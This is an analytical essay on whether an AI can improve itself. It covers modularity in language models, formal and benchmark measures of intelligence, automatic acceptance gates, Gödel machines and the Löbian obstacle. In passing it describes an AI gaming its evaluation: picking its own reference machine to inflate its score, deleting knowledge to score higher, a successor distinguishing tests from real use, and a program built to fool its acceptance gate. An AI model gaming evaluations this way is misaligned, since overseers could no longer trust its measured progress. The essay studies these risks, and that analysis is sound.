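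Modules do help with another of Finney's worries, that each improvement tends to make a program more complicated and therefore harder to improve again. Finney proposed dividing the gain in smartness by the gain in complexity. If a program has to become 20% more complicated to get 10% smarter, the result is 0.5, and the problem is growing faster than the ability to solve it. An AI made of modules doesn't have to understand all of itself at each step. "You look at a subsection, then modify that," as Yudkowsky put it that week. How much this helps depends on how independent the subsection is. In the example, redesigning the generator requires knowing the checker's speed, but not how the checker works.

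### Speed and architecture

Improving a module may do little for the whole system, even if the change harms nothing else. If the module takes 20% of the system's run time, making it infinitely fast leaves the other 80%, so the system runs 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as fast. Doubling the module's speed makes the system only 1/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 1.11, times as fast. Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law.

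The limit applies to one module at a time, so an AI can move on to the next. If five modules each take 20% of the run time and the AI doubles the speed of all five, the whole system runs twice as fast. The limit also holds only if the other modules still have the same work to do. In the earlier example, the checker spends nine-tenths of its time on wrong ideas. A generator that was right half the time would raise output from 1 to 5 without either module running any faster. So a module's share of run time is a poor guide to whether it is worth improving, and the AI again needs to measure the whole system.

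Yudkowsky did not think tuning the existing parts would be enough. In *Singularity Analysis*, he wrote that an AI without an understanding of its own architecture "can only optimize optimizers". With that understanding, it could write new abilities and new architectures. He guessed that this was the last big bottleneck before the AI took off, though he attached "no great force" to the guess.

This is a problem for Yudkowsky's reply to Finney. The architecture is the way the modules fit together, so testing a single module reveals little about whether a new architecture is better. A wholly new ability has no earlier version to compare it with, and the AI must first decide what would count as doing it well. Module tests work best for the early tuning, which he expected to run out, and worst for the redesign he thought everything depended on.

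### Choosing the tests

Some changes need no judgement. If a module gives exactly the same outputs in half the time and with no more memory, it is better on one test and worse on none. But a chess module that looks two moves further ahead may take ten times as long to move, and then someone has to decide how much time the extra depth is worth. Someone also had to decide that the AI should have a chess module. Finney's question, "better at what?", now applies to the choice of tests and the weight of each test.

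Emlyn O'Regan put this to Yudkowsky in *Seed AI* (O'Regan 1999), nine months after Finney's email. He argued that an AI needs a definition of "optimal" to optimize itself, which implies a frame of reference outside its code. He wrote that optimizing your code to make you better at optimizing your code had "an unfortunately circular and empty feel to it".

Yudkowsky replied that the AI would have no single module for optimizing code. Causal analysis, combinatorial design, a "heuristic soup" and the module for code would all contribute to that ability, and each would face different subproblems. The AI could improve each module according to how much it helps solve them. The modules would also together produce abilities unrelated to code, much as the heuristics in the earlier program EURISKO worked on problems other than improving heuristics. Yudkowsky went further than he had with Finney and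 claimed that the AI doesn't strictly need outside problems, because the subproblems of self-optimization are diverse enough to prevent circularity.

Using many different standards isn't enough to avoid the circle, because a hundred standards that refer only to one another are as empty as one that refers only to itself. Improving one module at a time can still avoid it, because there are facts about code that the AI can check. If the causal module predicts that deleting a line will crash the program, the AI can delete the line and see. So O'Regan was wrong if he meant that the test must concern something other than the AI's code. The result only has to be independent of the AI's rating of itself. But an AI that practised only on its own code would have evidence only of its skill with that code. This wouldn't show whether the skill carries over to physics or should count as intelligence.

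Yudkowsky replied to Finney's comparison with the Browns, alien engineers with narrow talents, by predicting that seed AIs would at first become rather extreme specialists in programming. He added that they wouldn't be true Browns unless they could rebuild themselves into Mediators, another caste of the species, "if the situation called for it". A situation calls for one set of skills rather than another only if the AI is trying to achieve something, so this answer relies on a goal other than intelligence to determine how the skills are weighted.

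### Networks that nobody assembled

Yudkowsky's exception has since become the usual case. Developers of large language models train a single network rather than writing separate modules for causality and similarity. Training can change all of the network's billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, at once. Researchers have to look for modules afterwards, usually by disabling some of the network's units (its "neurons") and seeing which abilities get worse.

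Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six models of 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks in four domains (language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning). For each task, they estimated which 0.1% of neurons mattered most, then disrupted those neurons while the model did a different task. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average if the second task came from the same domain and by 2.5% if it came from another. Language was the most separate domain. Disrupting the neurons for one language task reduced accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on tasks outside language.

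*Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) found that in smaller models, with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, the answer depends on how one divides the domains. A neuron counted as selective if one of four domains accounted for more than 60% of its average activity summed over all four. For broad academic subjects, none of 939,008 neurons qualified, although a simple classifier could identify the subject of a question from the network's activity more than 85% of the time. For English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, between 0.65% and 1.14% qualified, and disabling the most selective neurons for one of these did almost no damage to the others.

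The code neurons also matter for mathematics. Disabling them lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 16 to 24 percentage points more than disabling the same number of random neurons did. An AI that improved its "code module" and tested it only on code could therefore become worse at mathematics without detecting it. The overlap between code and mathematics fits the results from the larger models, since Han and colleagues treat arithmetic, logic and code as one domain and find that tasks within it share neurons.

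The number of modules is also partly up to the researcher. In *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026), Yu, Li and colleagues divided a small model's neurons into 10 groups, one of which handled programming in general. When they used 20 groups, the programming group split into several more specialized ones. A module also need not be a group of neurons, so sorting neurons into groups can miss it. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026), Saha, Bergen and Khosla trained small networks on 11 simple cognitive tasks, then looked for one removal that would harm only the first of two tasks and another that would harm only the second. In one type of network, removing neurons gave a separation score of 0.00, while removing combinations of activity spread across many neurons gave 0.47.

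All these experiments damage a part, whereas Yudkowsky's reply requires improving one. Han and colleagues suggest that separate neurons let a network learn about one domain without overwriting another, but they did not test this. The nearest thing to a test is knowledge editing, in which researchers alter selected weights to change what a model states about particular facts. *ManiEdit* (2026) reports the results of 500 edits in a row to a model with 7 billion weights. With two of the older methods, accuracy on three unrelated language tasks was close to zero after 100 edits. Guessing would get about half the answers right on such tasks, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. With the paper's new method, accuracy stayed within 1–2% of the original throughout.

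Other results are less dramatic. *FisherEdit* (2026) reports that two older methods lowered scores on coding and science questions, while its own method kept them stable. In *FABLE* (2026), every method tried on one of the models, including the paper's own, caused a slight decline. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right, found no observable loss of general ability. Researchers who introduce a new method have a reason to choose comparisons in which the old ones do badly, so the worst figures may not be typical. Still, edits can clearly be either harmless or ruinous, and the researchers could tell which only by testing the model on tasks that the edits were not supposed to affect. Changing a fact is also a much smaller task than improving an ability such as causal reasoning.

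The best defence of the modular reply today is that the network is only one part of a larger process. Developers also write training code, tools for the model to use, and kernels, the small programs that carry out the network's arithmetic on its chips. An AI could improve many of these separately. A new kernel has to produce the same numbers as the old one, within a small rounding error, in less time, which is the kind of plain test Yudkowsky had in mind. Training data are harder to judge. Developers can check them for errors and duplicates, but to learn whether they make a model more capable, they have to train a network on them and test it on separate problems from outside the network, as Yudkowsky had said of pattern-catchers.

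## Can general intelligence be defined and measured well enough to be a target?

Anyone who tests a module or a network on outside problems has to choose the problems, and Yudkowsky's reply to Finney left that choice to the programmer. A definition of general intelligence might supply the task score *r* for any machine without anyone having to decide how much weight to give chess relative to physics.

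### A score over all environments

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter started from ten definitions by psychologists and others. They concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned this into an equation:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *R*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in *E*.

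- *π* is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- *μ* is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *R*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
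- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer, the reference machine.
- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. If the guess is right, the agent keeps the coins. When the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one head. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess.

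The term 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the weight of each environment. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth. Equal weights are impossible because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, even though the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

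On Legg and Hutter's measure, Deep Blue would score very low, because it excels in one complicated environment that has a tiny weight and fails nearly everywhere else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards would score higher, and a program that plans two steps ahead would score higher still. Legg and Hutter illustrate the value of planning with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward immediately, while climbing earns nothing until the agent slides down a step later. Even though rewards halve with each step, climbing and sliding earns about five times as much over two steps as resting.

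Nothing in the formula refers to successors or to self-improvement, so it isn't circular. It can also compare two machines that have both surpassed people, which Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine could not do. The weights add up to at most 1, as do the rewards in any environment, so Υ never exceeds 1. A bound of this kind gives the equation for *V* a single solution. A designer could therefore use Υ as the task score *r*, and a pure builder like X would still get credit for the machines it leads to.

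Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. To find *K* for an environment, one has to rule out every program shorter than the best one found, and no general method can tell whether each of those shorter programs will ever stop running. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call Υ "only asymptotically computable". A computer can produce better and better estimates, but there is no general way to tell how far off the latest one is.

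Legg and Hutter don't think this makes it a bad definition. They compare it with the definition of a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, which nobody can check completely. Defining a random sequence as one that passes some list of tests would be worse, since someone could then build a patterned sequence that passes them all. The comparison is fair, but an AI with Υ as its goal would have to work from such a list, and a design that merely passes the tests would look like an improvement.

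For a practical test, Legg and Hutter suggest generating environments at random, running the agent in each and weighting the results by program length. They also suggest replacing *K* with a computable measure that counts running time as well as length. The AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo had already used such a measure to grade letter puzzles in his C-Test. The sequence a, d, g, j (next letter m) has a complexity of 9, and a, a, z, c, y, e, x (next letter g) has a complexity of 12. The C-Test gave sensible results with people, but they only had to spot patterns, never to act on anything.

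### The choice of reference machine

The choice of reference machine is a bigger problem for Υ than the fact that Υ can't be computed. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe on one machine may take 30 on another. This hardly matters for most uses of Kolmogorov complexity, because an interpreter lets one machine run another's programs. The two values of *K* can therefore differ by no more than the length of an interpreter, which is trivial if the object takes a million bits to describe. But in Υ the difference appears in an exponent, so 20 extra bits reduce an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

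Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a market. Agent A does better in the maze, and agent B does better in the market.

| Agent | Reward in maze | Reward in market | Score with weights 0.9 (maze) and 0.1 (market) | Score with weights 0.1 (maze) and 0.9 (market) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.85 |

A's first score is 0.9 · 0.8 + 0.1 · 0.3 = 0.75, and the others are calculated the same way. The agents are the same in both columns, but their ranking switches when the maze's weight falls below 0.6. A shift of just over six bits in the relative lengths of the two descriptions, less than one typed character, changes the weights from nine to one in favour of the maze to nine to one against it.

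If A did better in both environments, no choice of weights could put B ahead. But Jan Leike and Hutter later proved, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), that when *E* contains every computable environment, no agent does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere. Their proof takes a point at which two agents act differently and builds an environment that leads up to that point, then rewards one of them forever and gives the other nothing. So whenever two agents earn different rewards in some environment, some weights put the first ahead and others put the second ahead.

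They also proved more drastic results about AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's that gets the highest possible Υ when it uses the same reference machine as the measure. An environment can be designed so that AIXI's first action leads to "hell" (no reward, forever) and any other first action leads to "heaven" (full reward, forever). If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001 and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. Any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, can score as close to the maximum as one likes, given the right reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

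The last result means that a self-improving AI could reach a nearly perfect score without improving at all if it could choose its own reference machine. The programmer therefore has to fix the machine beforehand, and that choice determines which abilities the AI will develop.

One can object that these reference machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that people should consider them unnatural. Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged that rankings can change with the machine, but they expected a change from one simple machine to another to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. That may well be true, but it is hard to say which machines are natural. Markus Müller tried to decide this by how easily machines simulate one another, but his method gave no stable answer. Another idea is to accept only machines that can run a standard machine's programs with a short interpreter.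 Leike and Hutter reply that this just moves the choice to the standard machine. It also wouldn't exclude much. One of their bad machines makes AIXI stick to a fixed routine as long as it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward, and that machine needs only about ten extra bits to run the standard machine's programs.

Other critics question the preference for simplicity itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights, which leaves 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) as one set of weights among many.

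### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

Some critics go further and argue that universal intelligence is impossible. They appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. According to these theorems, any two algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible problems, if each problem is weighted equally.

For example, three coin tosses have eight possible sequences. One predictor always guesses that the third toss will repeat the second, and another always guesses that it will differ. Each is right for four of the eight sequences, and no other rule does better. But suppose that three heads and three tails each have a probability of 3/8, and the other six sequences share the remaining 1/4 equally. Then the first predictor is right with probability 5/6 and the second with probability 1/6.

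Legg and Hutter answer that the theorems do not apply to Υ, because Υ does not weight all environments equally. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) makes a similar point about practical problems. Nearly all possible sequences of data are patternless, and fewer than one string in 500 can be compressed by ten or more bits. Real data usually have patterns, and a preference for simple answers is enough to learn from data with a simple structure.

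So the theorems rule out a machine that is better at everything, and one that is better on average if every conceivable problem counts equally. They allow one that is better at the problems that actually arise. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car. Nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it would start without any knowledge of roads. Google's driving system has that knowledge and would drive far better, although AIXI would beat it in environments unrelated to driving.

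The guaranteed loss may also be harmless. The first coin predictor does badly on sequences that seldom occur, and an AI might likewise improve elsewhere by getting worse at predicting noise. Yampolskiy warns that a gain in one area may bring a loss in another, but he means losses that people would notice. Such losses sometimes happen, as the ruinous knowledge edits showed, but no theorem determines whether they will happen in a particular system. Even then, an AI that gets slightly worse at chess and much better at everything else has improved by most people's weights.

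### How efficiently a system learns

The AI researcher François Chollet rejects a single scale for all possible minds. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that trying to build universal intelligence is "conceptually unsound", because one has to begin with some range of tasks. People seem general only because they rarely meet the tasks they are bad at. For example, they are good at finding the shortest route through a set of points on a page, but much worse at finding the longest.

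Chollet also argues that skill is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge or training data. OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, non-champion players found ways to beat it reliably.

His own definition is about learning. A system is intelligent to the extent that it turns what it starts with and what it experiences into new skills. Take a task that the system always manages to learn. That task contributes the following to its score:

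value · skill level · generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

The system's intelligence is the average of each task's contribution over all tasks in the chosen range. A task contributes correspondingly less if training succeeds only some of the time. Someone assigns each task a number for its value and another for the required skill level. The other three quantities are fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. *Priors* are the part of this program that the system's initial state supplies. *Experience* is the relevant new information that the system receives in training. *Generalization difficulty* is the part of the program that would still be missing given both the initial system and the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly.

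Suppose two systems learn the same task to the same level, with a generalization difficulty of 0.4 and priors of 0.1 for both. The first needs experience of 0.1 and the second 0.3. Leaving aside value and skill level, we divide difficulty by the sum of priors and experience, so the first scores 0.4/0.2 = 2 and the second 0.4/0.4 = 1. By this measure, the first is twice as intelligent on this task because it needed less experience.

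This definition isn't circular either. The formula refers to learning, but the tasks to be learned have their own scoring rules. Chollet is open about its other assumptions. Someone has to choose the range of tasks and the value of each, and he calls those values subjective. He proposes human tasks and human-like priors, which are basic assumptions about objects, agents, small numbers and geometry. The program lengths again assume a fixed reference machine, and nobody can calculate them exactly. He doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one.

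If an AI already contains the solution to a task, the formula's generalization difficulty is zero, and so is the AI's score on that task. An AI that can rewrite itself could raise that score by deleting the solution and learning it again from a few examples. If the score were its final goal, it would therefore have a reason to forget things. Developers who compare fixed systems don't have this problem, since they decide what each system starts with. But Chollet also suggests using a computable version of the formula as the objective when building intelligent systems, and a designer who did so would have to prevent this forgetting.

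### Tests as proxies

Since nobody can calculate either formula, a self-improving AI would have to rely on tests. Yampolskiy suggests "machine friendly IQ tests" that correlate strongly with the *g* factor. Psychologists extract this factor statistically from test results, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

Finney expected IQ tests to stop being useful once machines were far beyond people. Legg and Hutter point out that the tests can fail much sooner, because they rely on the test-taker not being a collection of special-purpose routines for answering IQ questions. That is a safe assumption about a person, but a programmer could write separate routines for number sequences, shapes and verbal analogies. The program might get a respectable IQ and be nearly useless at anything else. Chollet makes a related point by comparing *g* to physical fitness.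 People's performance at running, swimming and sit-ups would correlate too, but this doesn't mean that a fit person could cope on the surface of Venus. The correlation is a fact about human bodies, and the abilities of an AI that rewrites itself to pass tests may not correlate in a similar way.

Detecting small improvements also takes many tests. Turchin includes this in what he calls the intelligence-measuring problem. He estimates that confirming a 1% improvement in a chess program takes more than 10,000 games, with a result such as 5,050 wins to 4,950. That estimate is optimistic, because if two equally good programs played 10,000 games without draws, one chosen in advance would win at least 5,050 about one time in six. Reducing that chance to about one in forty at the same winning percentage takes 40,000 games. An AI that tested a thousand useless changes to that standard would still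 accept more than twenty of them on average.

### Benchmarks that wear out

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to be easy for people and hard to solve by memory or brute force. After systems beat the first version using large amounts of computing power, he and his colleagues made a harder one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that the best entry in the harder version's 2025 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles.

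*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third version, which puts a system into unfamiliar environments and counts the moves it needs to solve them. To beat the benchmark, a system must need no more moves than people do, on average, in private environments it has never seen. The number of moves is an imperfect stand-in for several resources, including data, time, computing power and risk. Two systems that need the same number of moves get the same score, even if one computes for an hour before each move and the other moves immediately.

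A score on such a test can also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and may record earlier moves. An AI could redesign its harness and raise its score without changing the model. By Chollet's definition, though, any knowledge of the task that developers built into the harness would count among the system's priors.

An AI that keeps only the changes that raise its benchmark score will have no more changes to keep once it gets everything right. Measuring the resources it uses as well as its accuracy can keep a benchmark useful for longer. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that systems with similar accuracy on the ARC puzzles differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, so efficiency can still distinguish them. However, Legg and Hutter would not count using less computing power as a gain in intelligence. They argue that a rat with human-level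 abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain is smaller.

Even a benchmark on which AI systems can still score higher may measure something narrower than its designers hoped. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that tests like Chollet's may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. The best defence would be a statistical link between success on the benchmark and success on a range of real tasks, which is the evidence Chollet himself asks for. An AI that trains on the benchmark can weaken that link, so someone would have to recheck it for each new version of the AI.

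### Tests that a system writes for itself

If people can't write hard tests fast enough, perhaps the AI can. *Absolute Zero* (2025) has a language model both invent and solve programming tasks. Each task is to predict a given program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct a program from examples of what it does. To invent a task of the first two kinds, the model looks at a few earlier examples and writes a new program with an input. The computer then tries the program and accepts the task only if the code runs, passes a safety check and gives the same output each time. For the third kind, the model takes a stored program and writes new inputs and a short description, and the computer runs the program to get the outputs.

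Running the code provides the outside check. The model can be mistaken about what its program does, but the stored answer is the program's actual output. This makes the method much safer than training on a model's own verdicts, and it fits Yudkowsky's claim that an AI can practise on its own code without circular reasoning.

Running a program doesn't show that it was worth writing. It is easy to make a task harder without making it more useful, for example by asking for the result of scrambling a number a thousand times. Measuring difficulty by complexity doesn't solve this. Legg and Hutter describe an environment that can be as complex as one likes but is trivially easy, because it gives full reward whatever the agent does. A model left to invent its own tasks could drift toward something like the superhuman anagrams that worried Finney, even while getting every answer right.

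Progress is also hard to measure with such tests, because the tests change along with the model. If the first and tenth versions each solve half of their own tasks, the equal scores don't show whether the model has improved. Each version has to be tested on the other's tasks. If the tenth solves 95% of the first one's tasks and the first solves only 10% of the tenth's, the tenth is clearly better at tasks of this kind. Showing that it is better at anything else requires a test from outside the series.

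Researchers have used games longer than any other kind of test that grows harder by itself. A program that plays against copies of itself always has an opponent at its own level, and the rules determine who wins. AlphaZero became superhuman at Go and chess this way. But as of 2019, Chollet knew of no application of AlphaGo or AlphaZero outside board games.

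## Can an AI judge a successor that is more capable than itself?

Few activities outside board games have rules that determine which of two programs is better. Finney asked how he could evaluate an intelligence with abilities he couldn't understand. Yudkowsky replied that he wouldn't have to. "The intelligence evaluates itself," he wrote, and asked when Einstein had last consulted a college dropout about his own cognitive abilities.

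That answer is incomplete, because the AI has to decide whether to adopt a change before it has changed. Suppose someone offers the dropout a pill that, according to the label, will give him Einstein's mind. He has to decide whether to swallow it without Einstein's ability to judge the result.

The AI could make the change first and judge it afterwards, since Yudkowsky expected it to be able to undo changes. This works if the change leaves the AI's judgement intact, but if the change damages that judgement, the new version may rate itself highly and see no reason to go back. The old version can avoid this by making the decision itself, but then it needs a test it can apply to a more capable system. If it leaves the decision to the new version, it needs a reason to trust that version's verdict.

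### Checking and finding

Judging an answer often takes much less ability than producing it. For example, someone looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 could try the prime numbers in order. They would fail 22 times before reaching 83, which goes into 8,051 exactly 97 times. Checking the answer takes one multiplication. A judge that can only multiply can therefore confirm that its successor factors numbers the judge can't. It doesn't matter whether the successor found the factors by slow search or by some insight the judge could never follow.

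A judge can sometimes use a system's track record instead of checking its individual answers. A chess beginner who can't tell whether a grandmaster's move is good can still count the grandmaster's wins. Someone who knows no meteorology can record how often it rains on days when a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain.

Other claims are much harder to check. If a successor proposes a route through 50 cities, anyone can add up its length, but confirming that no shorter route exists may take as much work as finding the shortest route. Long-term consequences are even harder to check, because a judge can't observe the results of a ten-year plan until the ten years are over, and by then it can't go back and try a different plan. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, made this point about a machine that has to act throughout its life. The machine could test only one way of behaving, because the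 test would take its whole life.

Taste in research, the ability to choose problems worth working on, is similarly hard to judge. A judge can check a theorem's proof without knowing whether the theorem was worth proving. A good line of research may look no better than a bad one for years, and nobody finds out what the rejected projects would have achieved.

A claim that a successor is safe covers everything it might do. A judge that sees no failures in 3,000 independent trials can be about 95% confident that failures happen less than once in 1,000 trials, provided later use resembles the trials. It can't rule out a failure that happens once in a million trials, or one that happens only in circumstances the trials left out. A more capable successor is harder to test because it may think of actions the judge never thought to test, and it may be able to tell a trial from real use.

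### What an automatic test can't guarantee

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) states some of these limits mathematically. It considers an automatic gate, a procedure that always stops and either accepts or rejects a proposed new version of a program. An ideal gate would accept every real improvement and nothing else. The paper proves that no gate can do this for all possible programs if improvement depends on what a program does with no limit on its running time.

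The proof builds a program that the gate misjudges. Suppose the current program outputs 0 where the right output is 1. The proposed replacement contains a copy of the gate and runs it on the proposal for its own adoption. If the copy accepts, the replacement outputs 0, so the gate has accepted a program no better than the old one. If the copy rejects, the replacement outputs 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement. Keeping the gate secret makes such a program harder to write, but the program still exists.

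This worst case doesn't rule out useful tests. A gate can determine exactly what a finite number of candidates do within a time limit by running them all. The trick then fails because a candidate can't finish running a copy of the gate within the limit. But the gate needs more computing time than it allows each candidate, and a slow gate judging much faster successors may not have enough.

A time limit also creates a problem that needs no trickery. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs in which each scores higher than the last under the time limit and lower without it. With ten tasks and five updates, some of the versions look like this:

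| Version | Right and fast enough | Right but too slow | Wrong | Score under the limit | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After 1 update | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| After 3 updates | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| After 5 updates | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update speeds up one slow task and ruins another. The gate accepts all five updates, and the program ends up able to do half of what it could at the start. Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the test from time to time with a longer limit, which would expose the loss here. A plan whose results take ten years to appear would need a ten-year limit.

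### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

A proof can cover cases that nobody has tested, and checking a proof is mechanical even if finding it took genius. Schmidhuber used this in a theoretical design, the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. It works as follows:

1. The designer supplies a utility function *u*. In the standard case, *u* is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life.
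2. The designer also supplies axioms. These describe the hardware, the machine's initial program, the costs of its operations, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and *u* itself.
3. The initial program has a part that deals with the environment and a part that searches for proofs. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites of the program together with possible proofs about them.
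4. The searcher looks for a proof that switching to a particular rewrite at a particular time gives a higher value of *u* than leaving the program as it is.
5. If it finds such a proof and there is still time to switch, the machine runs the rewrite, which can replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

A program that does not switch now keeps searching and makes any better rewrite it finds later. A proof that switching now is better therefore also shows that waiting for another rewrite would be worse. This is why Schmidhuber calls each rewrite "globally optimal".

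The old version doesn't have to predict what the new one will think or do. Schmidhuber gives the example of doubling the speed of one of the proof searcher's own subroutines. It may be easy to prove that this change is worth the short time it takes, without calculating the utility of making it or of not making it.

Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, and by "optimal" it means optimal according to *u*. If *u* rewards the machine for repeating one simple action as fast as possible, the best rewrite may delete the proof searcher and most of the other software. He accepts that in such environments the machine gets the most reward by "becoming dumb". The machine can even replace *u*, but only if it proves that the replacement is better according to the old *u*. The design isn't circular, because the designer has answered "better at what?" in step 1, but it doesn't guarantee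 that the machine becomes more intelligent.

The machine has to ignore every improvement it can't prove. Moser and colleagues show that, for the kind of score in their proof, any gate that accepts only proven improvements misses infinitely many real ones. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much either when a rewrite's usefulness can't be proved. But engineers regularly adopt unproven changes because they worked in trials.

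A proof about the outside world is also only as reliable as its axioms. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objects that such proofs are no more reliable than statistical calculations, since both start from assumed probabilities. The objection is weaker for claims about code. A proof that two routines always give the same output needs no assumptions about events outside the computer, though it does assume that the hardware works as described.

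### The Löbian obstacle

An AI that relies on proof also has trouble trusting a successor that reasons exactly as it does, a problem called the Löbian obstacle. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied this problem for agents that approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves.

Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove from its axioms that the action is safe, and it is considering a successor with the same axioms and the same rule. It can't foresee everything the successor will do, so it wants a general guarantee. It knows, for example, that the successor will open a certain valve only if the axioms prove that opening the valve is safe. To conclude that the successor will open the valve only if doing so is safe, it needs the principle "if the axioms prove that opening the valve is safe, then opening the valve is safe", and it needs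 the corresponding principle for every other action.

The logician Martin Löb proved that if the axioms prove the principle for some statement, they also prove the statement itself. An AI that could prove the principle for every action could therefore prove that every action is safe, including opening a valve that floods the building.

Let P be "opening the valve is safe", and let □P mean "the axioms prove P". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) identifies the rules the derivation needs, which amount to the AI being able to follow simple reasoning about its own proofs. The derivation also needs a sentence L that refers to itself: "If the axioms prove L, then P."

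1. The AI has proved the principle □P → P.
2. Suppose the axioms prove L. Then they prove what L says, which is □L → P.
3. If the axioms prove L, they also prove □L, because the AI can check the proof of L and confirm that it is one.
4. From □L → P and □L, the axioms prove P. So □L → □P.
5. Combining this with the principle in step 1 gives □L → P.
6. But □L → P is exactly what L says, so the AI has now proved L, and therefore also □L.
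7. From steps 5 and 6, P follows.

The argument uses no facts about valves, so it applies to any other action. An AI with consistent axioms can therefore have the principle only for actions it can already prove safe, and it doesn't need the principle for those.

This problem doesn't depend on the successor being more capable. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that an AI of this kind can't affirm that even its present reasoning is sound. It could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but if each successor did the same, the axioms would keep getting weaker, which is the opposite of what self-improvement is meant to achieve. *Paradoxes of rational agency* also describes ways to limit this decline by constructing an endless line of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive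 power.

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem covers only rewrites that the machine proves useful, and it establishes that these are optimal. Löb's theorem doesn't refute this result, but it makes some of the proofs hard to find. For example, a rewrite that installs a new proof searcher is useful only if the changes that searcher later approves are good. Because of Löb's theorem, the machine can't prove this with the obvious argument that the searcher will approve only what the axioms prove.

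An AI can get around the obstacle by asking the successor to prove that each action is safe, then checking the proof. If the proof is correct, the AI has itself proved that the action is safe, so it needs no general principle. But the original AI then has to stay in charge and approve every action, which may be too slow.

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares continued this work in *Vingean Reflection* (2015). They wanted an AI to reason reliably about its future versions even if those versions are far more intelligent, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the report. Another approach is to accept high probability instead of proof. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. He didn't show that such agents would approve successors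 like themselves, but the paper sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximize expected utility.

### Language models as their own judges

Experiments on language models test whether a system can judge answers without a proof or an answer sheet. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models answer each question 128 times and then rate their own answers. They kept the answers with good ratings and measured how much more accurate these were than the full set, a difference called the "generation-verification gap". If 40% of all the answers are right and 50% of the kept answers are right, the gap is 10 percentage points. Training the model on the kept answers can then make it more accurate.

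On school mathematics, larger models improved by rating their own answers, but the smallest models did not. On 3,610 trivia questions, filtering answers by these ratings never raised accuracy by as much as one percentage point, even for a model with 72 billion weights that answered 41% of the questions correctly. This makes sense because a model that hasn't learned a fact has no other way to check it.

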